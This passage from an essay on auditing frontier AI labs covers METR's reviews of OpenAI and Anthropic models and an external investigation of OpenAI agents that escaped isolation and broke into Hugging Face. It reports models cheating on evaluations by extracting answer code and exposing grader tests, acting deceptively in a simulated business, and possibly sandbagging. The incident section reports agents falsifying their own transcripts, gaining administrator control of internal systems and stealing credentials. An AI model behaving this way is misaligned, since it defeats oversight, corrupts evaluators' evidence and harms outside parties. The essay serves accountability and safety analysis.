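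The memorisation test takes less compute. The first checkpoint after the gap should still show traces of the data used before the gap. When Choi and colleagues spliced two GPT-2 runs together, those traces stopped abruptly at the join. A similar break would be evidence that the model came from a different run. Finding the traces would make a switch between runs less likely, but would not rule out extra training on undeclared data during the missing week.

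Sometimes a developer has no transcript at all for a training run. Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the parameters in their memory, so that inspectors can pick chips at random and ask for the matching transcripts. Without a transcript, an inspector can't tell whether a fingerprint came from a large run or a small one, so developers would have to keep transcripts for small runs too.

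Shavit also calculates how many chips to inspect. If a rule limited training to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a company owned 100,000 H100-class chips, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. A limit of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what GPT-3 needed, would require about 24,000 inspections a year for the same chance. The method covers only chips that inspectors know about and can monitor, so it depends on the same complete inventory as compute accounting. If many chips are reported lost or destroyed, Shavit would have inspectors investigate whether the owner is lying.

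Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, "just as in financial audits". This is stricter than ISA 705, which requires auditors to have evidence of an error before giving an adverse opinion.

### Which checks were ready in July 2025

A July 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues sets out six largely independent ways for countries to verify each other's large-scale AI work. Detecting code and data made to fool partial re-runs was still on its list of open research problems, two years after Choi and colleagues published their method.

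Three of these depend on people and need little new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, although their value depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal those staff are. Staff interviews are also simple and have precedents, but they may fail if staff can lie undetected. The third, national intelligence gathering, isn't available to a private auditor.

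The technical methods need more work. Some AI chips already have security features that could help record what they did, but Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around such checks until research advances. Devices that intercept traffic between chips still need a reliable way to show that a cluster ran only the declared job. A third method combines re-runs with power meters or similar sensors to confirm that the declared jobs account for all the computation. It needs better estimates of how much power a given job should draw, and probably separate computers that both sides trust.

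These assessments assume a country that is determined to cheat. An auditor invited by a company with untidy records faces an easier problem and could use re-runs sooner, as long as the auditor reports that a skilled forger might pass. Trusted computers may not be essential. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a segment on its own cluster and save more frequent checkpoints, so the auditor would have much shorter pieces to re-run.

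Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. They say a rule covering 90 percent of a frontier model's training data would be within that scope, but a rule covering all of it might not be, because a small amount of computation could break it. The sampling calculation is also less reliable for violations that use little computation.

### How much limited access costs an auditor

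Without a usable transcript, an auditor may have to rely on questioning the model. Developers often resist giving access to a model's internal calculations, citing trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much the lack of this access hampers an audit and whether an auditor can compensate with more queries or more computing power.

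They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. With the least access, a probe saw only the model's final answer. More access added the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), beginning with the one closest to the output. "Compute" in this study means the size of the auditor's probe, not the compute used to train a model. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of resources 64 times on three tasks:

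| | Estimating bias | Spotting swapped answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
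| Most useful resource | Queries and probe size | Access | Access, mainly to one hidden layer |
| Could other resources replace access? | Largely | Not if the probe saw only the final answer | Partly, depending on the model |

The bias task was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. With all but the smaller probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access to the model reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, an auditor could estimate the bias quite accurately from the model's final answers alone. This makes sense because the bias is a property of the answers, so an auditor who collects enough of them has little need to look inside the model.

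In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different question, and the probe had to detect these substitutions. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the final answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many queries they had.

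On average, access to the numerical score raised the result by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, which is closest to the question, added 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little. An auditor who gets answers only through the developer's own interface should therefore be cautious about assuming that those answers come from the right model and the right question.

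For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing records of language models giving honest and false answers to simple factual questions. The false answers came from models that had been told to deceive. On the same kind of score, access to one hidden layer improved detection by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when trained on 3,000 examples.

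Here, extra data could partly replace access. With 3,000 examples and no access to hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90, just below the 0.92 they reached with 100 examples and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 examples and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. How much access the extra data could replace also varied between models. On Mistral, more examples could fully make up for the missing layers, but on average they could not. A rule that set one level of access for every model could therefore require too much access in some audits and too little in others.

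The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on the others. When models lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, the probes did no better than guessing on two of the models. More training examples often made scores on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original kind. A high score on known kinds of lies is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would catch an unfamiliar one.

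These figures are a poor basis for setting access rules at frontier companies. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the largest language model had about a ninth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. Some of the published charts also show the best of 64 attempts, chosen by their test results, but a real auditor wouldn't know which attempt was best. The finding that an auditor needs different resources for different claims probably does carry over.

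Goyal and colleagues did not vary documentation or logs, although they suggest varying both in future work. The experiments therefore can't show how much an auditor loses when a scheduler log or an evaluation record is missing. They also give no evidence that querying a model can replace such records.

Goyal and colleagues also describe a 2025 "auditing game" in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used a language model with a hidden objective. Auditors with the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send prompts and read the replies did not. Access to the training data may have helped, but the successful auditors also had the parameters, so this comparison alone can't show which mattered more. Still, an auditor who has only a model's replies should not report that the model has no hidden objective just because they didn't find one.

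## METR reviews that rest on what the developer says

An evaluator who can test a model but can't see how it was trained usually has to ask the developer. METR has done this with OpenAI and Anthropic. Accountants would treat the answers as written representations. METR's published reports often show which conclusions depend on the answers, so readers can work out the effect of a wrong one.

### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5

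In August 2025, METR examined whether GPT-5, or a modestly better successor, could automate AI research or keep itself running outside human control. It judged both very unlikely. Its main measurement was the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

Such a figure can be too low for reasons that testing doesn't reveal. The developer may know of a tool that makes the model much better, or may have trained it in a way that hides an ability. METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about the model's expected capabilities, the pressures on it during training, ways to get its best performance, and the tools and access it had. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that neither its measurements nor its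 monitoring of the model's reasoning was misleading. METR redacted some details and exact wording of the checklist from the published report. Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong and said that none had affected the conclusions.

Three months later, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, on the same kinds of evidence. This time it published a table that matched each of its key assumptions with a summary of what OpenAI had said. It stated that it had not independently verified these statements and was assuming they were true. METR's reasoning implies what a false one would cost:

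| What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | What the conclusion would lose if it were false |
|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | The measured time horizon could be far too low |
| METR has every technique known to improve performance drastically | The same |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence that the model was trying its best |
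| The capabilities METR measured fit the growth in effective training compute | A main reason to see the model as an ordinary step up from GPT-5 |
| The model does no critical safety work, and no security work without human oversight | Some assurance that the model could not tamper with evidence; the time horizon would stand |
| Confidential facts behind METR's six-month forecast | Support for METR's upper limit of 20 hours on the time horizon |

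METR could measure how much some other doubts affected its estimate. It put the time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes when it counted 14 cheating runs, out of the 385 it checked, as failures. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to 3 hours 48 minutes, and excluding seven faulty tasks as well raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. None of these figures would have changed the conclusion. METR could not do the same for a false assurance, because it could not know how much a technique that OpenAI had withheld would improve the model's performance.

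An auditor with compute records could test part of the fourth assurance. "Effective" compute is the number of physical operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The auditor could use scheduler logs to confirm the number of operations but not the size of the adjustment.

METR also depended on OpenAI to know whether it was testing the right checkpoint. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that it had the final checkpoint. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR repeated them, but an evaluator working through an outside connection might never have noticed the bug without being told.

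The GPT-5 report included a note on METR's independence, and the Codex-Max report gives the terms in detail. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusion as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, including the one METR had strengthened with confidential answers.

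### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

METR got a closer look at Anthropic's evidence on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed that report in October 2025 and its successor, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. In May it published a review of a related argument about models automating research.

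| | Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Automated research, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-public evidence | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, checklist answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, results of internal monitoring |
| Redactions | Justified on balance | Acceptable, with one reason incompletely labelled | None to judge |
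| Main weakness | Evidence that the model could not hide its goals | Alignment tests that the model might recognise as tests; little evidence on the limits of its abilities | A survey of 16 employees |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees, but calls the evidence inadequate |

For the pilot, METR used a checklist similar to the one it had given OpenAI. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. If a developer penalises bad intentions in those notes, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

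METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the possibility of hidden goals as a significant issue. METR still agreed with the report's overall conclusion, partly because Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable on long tasks to do much damage even if it had hidden goals.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to mislead METR. To check, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR also asked how Anthropic calculated the growth in effective compute between models. Anthropic explained some of its method, but METR could not verify the estimates directly.

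Those compute estimates were among the few redactions that METR considered material to its assessment. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold them because they could help competitors, but asked the company to tell readers what kind of information was missing, which it did. METR's agreement that the conclusion also covered Claude Opus 4.1 rests on redacted information, so the public cannot verify that part.

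The report on Opus 4.6 had five redacted passages. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that publishing any of them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving readers' understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little downside. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published other facts that it had shared only in private. For example, Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4 percent of them. A basic human check of those environments found nothing that looked worse than the rest. This and other private information led METR to downgrade its objection from significant to minor. A finding that the redactions were harmless therefore does not show that the report was complete.

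METR's disagreements were fairly serious. It marked its view as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.6 had cheated on some of METR's tasks and behaved deceptively in a simulated business, and METR thought Anthropic's tests might have missed similar behaviour. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

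### A missing answer counted as a no

METR criticised Anthropic's employee survey more than any other evidence. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

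At first, three of the five had said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted them, and METR wrote in its March review that all five had changed their answers. METR later learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. In its May review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, a mistake METR had repeated in March.

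Even 16 clear answers would not have settled the matter, because the lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR also thought the survey could have pushed answers towards low risk, because its title mentioned the safety threshold at stake and only respondents who gave worrying answers received follow-up messages.

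METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but finds that the evidence Anthropic presented does not establish it. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. Its own tests persuaded it, along with months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research.

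Public use can't provide evidence until after the release decision, and it provides none for a model that a company uses only internally.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, says that Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that it had previously missed. If an auditor had asked during those months whether the safeguard was working, Anthropic could have honestly given a wrong answer. In late October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised METR as questioning a risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low, much as METR had done in the spring.

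### Anthropic's veto and METR's two versions

Anthropic could veto publication of either 2026 review. A published "agree" is therefore weaker evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked a "disagree". This concern is reduced because Anthropic let METR disclose each review while it was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review followed. It is also reduced because METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR says it wants to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

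METR has also changed how it handles corrections. During the pilot, its list of objections shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic revised its report. METR published only the final list. In 2026 it published two reviews of each report, one of the version it received and one of the revised version, and recommended reading the first review. This let readers see which problems the developer had fixed only after an outsider objected.

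### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the problem was METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the model before release, including its raw chain of thought. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use for grading.

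METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50 percent. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
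| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is neutral. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model.

METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust. This is a form of qualification because METR named the disputed matter and showed how much it could change the result, as an auditor does when reporting the possible effects of missing evidence. Each estimate holds only under its own scoring rule. METR went further by declining to choose among them, which in effect disclaimed a conclusion on the time horizon.

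METR still did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The trial runs alone could not have supported this conclusion. In November 2025, METR had considered a time horizon of 20 hours still too low for catastrophic risk of the kinds it was studying, and the three estimates for Sol fall on both sides of that figure. If OpenAI's scores were wrong, METR would be left with little more than the trend. Deliberate underperformance by the model could have hidden a danger, whereas undetected cheating in those scores would have made Sol look more capable than it was.

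METR also drew some reassurance from misbehaviour that OpenAI had found and reported, since a company that catches obvious cheating would probably also notice worse tendencies. This depends on OpenAI having shared the incidents that mattered. METR says it might worry more about a model with far fewer visible problems, because the model could have learned to evade detection. It also says that testing before release cannot settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

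### What readers do with the conditions

One objection to qualified wording is that people remember the finding and forget the condition. The available evidence, a handful of news reports rather than an experiment, suggests that the type of wording matters.

A condition on an estimate is easy to leave out because the sentence still makes sense without it. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Chan and Huamani open *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. Someone who read only the headline and first sentence would not learn that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks, that METR's staff partly disagreed, or that redactions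 limited what METR could say, all of which Chan and Huamani explain further down.

Redactions mattered more in that report than in the earlier reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a standard statement that, except where noted, its conclusions did not depend on important redacted information. By November, METR could no longer say this. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others accelerate too.

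An auditor can make a condition harder to drop by putting it first and naming the statement it depends on. For Codex-Max, that might read:

*If OpenAI has told us of every technique known to improve this model's performance drastically, we consider the model an ordinary step up from GPT-5. We have not verified OpenAI's statement, and if it is false we cannot estimate how far our measurement is too low.*

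A reporter can still cut the opening clause, but would have to do it deliberately.

Ranges survived better in the coverage of Sol. The headline of eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) consists of little besides the condition. But once a number is in print, people use it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the 11.3-hour estimate and then ranks Sol with it, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The PCAOB has a similar worry about auditors who list their procedures beside a disclaimer. A range is safest when every value in it supports the same answer, as with the scoring of Codex-Max. When the values point to different answers, the refusal to choose should come before the numbers:

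*We do not express a conclusion on the model's time horizon. Our estimates ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how we scored cheating, and no single figure should be quoted as our result.*

Press coverage made the refusal itself clear. Transformer put it in the headline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the performance figures barely usable. R&D World gave all three estimates and quoted METR's statement that none was robust. These outlets write for people who follow technology, and a model that cheats too much to measure is newsworthy. A disclaimer on one line of a compute report would probably get less attention. The press can also overstate a refusal, as when newspapers report the Pentagon's disclaimers as failed audits.

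METR anticipated one such misreading. Both the Codex-Max and Sol reports open with a note that OpenAI had to approve the text, and a footnote to that note warns that the public should not rely on these evaluations as robust formal oversight. The warning is more important than the note and would be harder to miss beside the conclusion on risk, which is the part reporters and developers are most likely to quote.

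## The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach

In most of its reviews, METR had to rely on the developer's account of anything it couldn't see. After a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, METR's staff could read many of the records directly. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can attack vulnerable software, with tens of thousands of AI agents working in parallel. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but some got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

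On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and the outside investigators published their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the investigators' findings and the terms on which OpenAI let them work.

### The terms of access

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and joined on a contract with METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

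1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The last question was OpenAI's addition. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

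METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and spent roughly $400,000 in credits on the analysis. The investigators could not query the internal research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but they could request data and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

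OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases the other excerpts. The report opens with METR's standard statement that no unmarked redaction was important to the conclusions. That statement doesn't cover records the investigators never saw.

In a footnote, the investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Accountants would treat that worry as a threat to independence even though METR took no fee, and readers can't tell which passages it affected.

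### What the investigators read, sampled and never saw

The investigators worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board the agents had improvised, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators read selected passages and left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

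The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board. OpenAI gave a written representation that the investigators had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or examine how training had produced the behaviour.

During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these records were complete, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. For 15 messages about the attack, they found only three of the authors. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

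Wijk and colleagues had reported this gap as a limitation in their draft. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their records, though their itemised breakdown adds up to 101, so they probably counted one message twice. They concluded that these agents produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. "At least 95 percent" would be safer, because if the true share were exactly 95 percent, a sample of 100 would still give 99 or more matches about 4 percent of the time. Many transcripts have gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could see a bit over 90 percent of the activity.

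The test can't detect agents that communicated only through other channels, because it starts from messages on the main board. The investigators believe those channels carried a small minority of the communication. Agents may also have edited the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since some had gained administrator rights that could have let them do so. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

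The extra data changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

### Findings sorted by their evidence

| Finding | Main evidence | Effect of the limits | The investigators' wording |
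|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Text search of the logs | Slight | "Roughly" |
| They sent over 70,000 messages and files | Copy of the board | Slight | "Over" |
| About 700 joined the attack | AI classification of transcripts | Moderate | "Roughly" |
| Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored | AI reading of agents' reasoning | Serious | "Seemed primarily motivated" |
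| Agents rarely tried to deceive humans | AI searches that found few cases | Serious | Cannot rule out clearer cases |
| How training led to the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's fixes work | Not examined | No conclusion possible | "Out of scope" |

The first two numbers are close to simple tallies. More complete records might raise them a little, but a few missing transcripts could not change the finding that the operation was large. The figure of 700 depends more on judgement, because the classifier also counted preparatory steps, such as looking for exposed passwords, as participation. A stricter definition would give a lower number.

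GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. They did catch ordinary mistakes. The model's search for falsified transcripts found 96, about 7 percent of the total, but missed at least one that the investigators already knew about, so they reported the result as "at least 96".

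The finding about motive is weaker. The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer (the program that marks the answers) and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 showed both. When the AI picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

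Training can also make an agent's written reasoning a poor guide to its motives, and OpenAI redacted part of the explanation of how it had trained the main model. The investigators had no access to that model, so they could not tell new copies exactly how the scoring worked and check whether the copies still tried to break in. This limitation matters a great deal for claims about motive but hardly affects the counts.

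A few clear quotations are enough to show that some agents knew the attack was outside their task, but a negative claim, such as that no agent tried to warn a human, needs far more evidence. The investigators' search found between three and six agents that considered raising the alarm and none that did so. This supports saying that the investigators found no attempt, but not that no agent tried.

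The investigators also left open whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI had handled the response. An auditor could put all this in one short conclusion:

*In our opinion, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The reasoning we examined suggests that many joined the attack to learn how the test was scored, but we could not test this on the main model. We express no conclusion on why OpenAI failed to stop them or on whether its fixes will work.*

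### How far OpenAI's report confirms the findings

The two reports agree on the main points. An internal research model did most of the hacking and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says. Both trace the trouble partly to test tasks that had no valid solution. Wijk and colleagues reached this view by reading transcripts, while OpenAI counted tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22 percent of the 898 tasks in the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

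The two accounts' agreement is only limited confirmation, because both rely on OpenAI's logs. The investigators took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. OpenAI's report also drew on the investigators' work, as OpenAI (2026) had said in a July update that it would. Wijk and colleagues published the same joint investigation on Redwood's site, so Redwood's report is not a third account.

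Hugging Face's own records are better corroboration. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and had found the address of an OpenAI system during its own investigation. Hugging Face also reported cutting off access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. This is good evidence of who broke in and when, but it can't show why, because the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's logs.

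OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) had given a similar account in July, when it covered Hugging Face's own review of the incident. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents' interest in the scorer. Most of the agents they sampled showed both interests, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either account. It is safe to say that the agents wanted a passing score without solving the task as intended.

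The reports also differ on smaller facts. Wijk and colleagues say that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while OpenAI says it found 14 in what appears to be the same discovery. OpenAI also says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found false outputs in the transcripts they received. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different records from those transcripts, but neither report settles this.

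Several important claims come only from OpenAI:

- Agents were already exchanging messages through the same software in May.
- On 27 June, staff investigated an alert about the agents' activity and advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- Cheating increased during the training runs that led to the main model.
- On 19 July, agents gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's own research systems.
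- The monitoring now in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.
- The instructions and software used in its public products can make such attacks over 100 times less likely.

The admissions are more believable than the claims about safeguards, because OpenAI had little reason to invent failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. OpenAI tested its safeguards after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, and it calls some of the experiments preliminary. The investigators thought OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber requests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their scope.

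### Whether the scope was too narrow

Goyal and colleagues cite the case as a sign that nobody has settled how much authority auditors should have. They describe the investigation as the only external one, and point to the seven questions, the lack of access to the main model and OpenAI's control over redactions. They add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The security firm CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI check its findings, but its role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

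The investigation's dates excluded much of OpenAI's conduct. The window opened after the first warning signs in May and closed before agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. OpenAI had a reason for each date. On 26 June an agent first gained administrator access to the software that hosted the message board, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. These are sensible limits for an inquiry into how the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not for one into why OpenAI didn't stop them sooner. METR could not demand records or publish its findings without OpenAI's consent, whereas a federal board investigating an airliner crash in the United States can do both without the airline's consent.

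There is still a good case for a quick, narrow inquiry. According to The Decoder, METR said before the report came out that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after reaching their agreement. They arrived while OpenAI was still investigating, so its staff could collect data for them and answer questions about it.

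Working quickly weakened the early findings, though. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, and the investigators wrote in the draft that followed that they could not reach confident conclusions. The later visits resolved much of this uncertainty without adding any questions to the list. With more time under the same terms, people could have checked more of the AI's labels, which would have improved the evidence on motive. More time would not have shown whether OpenAI responded properly to the alert of 27 June, because the agreement excluded the company's handling of the incident.

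## Outside assessors inside OpenAI, July to December 2026

METR and Redwood Research did other work inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 besides the Hugging Face inquiry. From 21 July to 11 August, each organisation sent one researcher to try out an "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work on a developer's premises with access to its internal systems. They reviewed how OpenAI monitors its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Reuters described the terms on 22 October, in a report that CNA carried.

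The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier work. METR said that OpenAI redacted some findings, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in the Hindustan Times article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

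Readers of the summary therefore know that material is missing but can't tell which conclusions this affects. OpenAI had a good reason to keep the full report private, because details of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help attackers, and perhaps any AI agent that found them online. But a sentence on how the cuts affected the findings would have helped attackers very little. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

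The assessors were clearer about two other limits. Their review covers the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked. Later changes don't affect the finding that the system had weaknesses on that date, but a reader in October can't use that finding to judge how good the monitoring is now.

OpenAI also told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. The assurance is a written representation, and a fairly narrow one, because it excludes weaknesses that didn't affect production safeguards. An auditor asked by OpenAI to confirm the fixes would have to disclaim a conclusion until someone repeated the tests.

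### Four agreements in November

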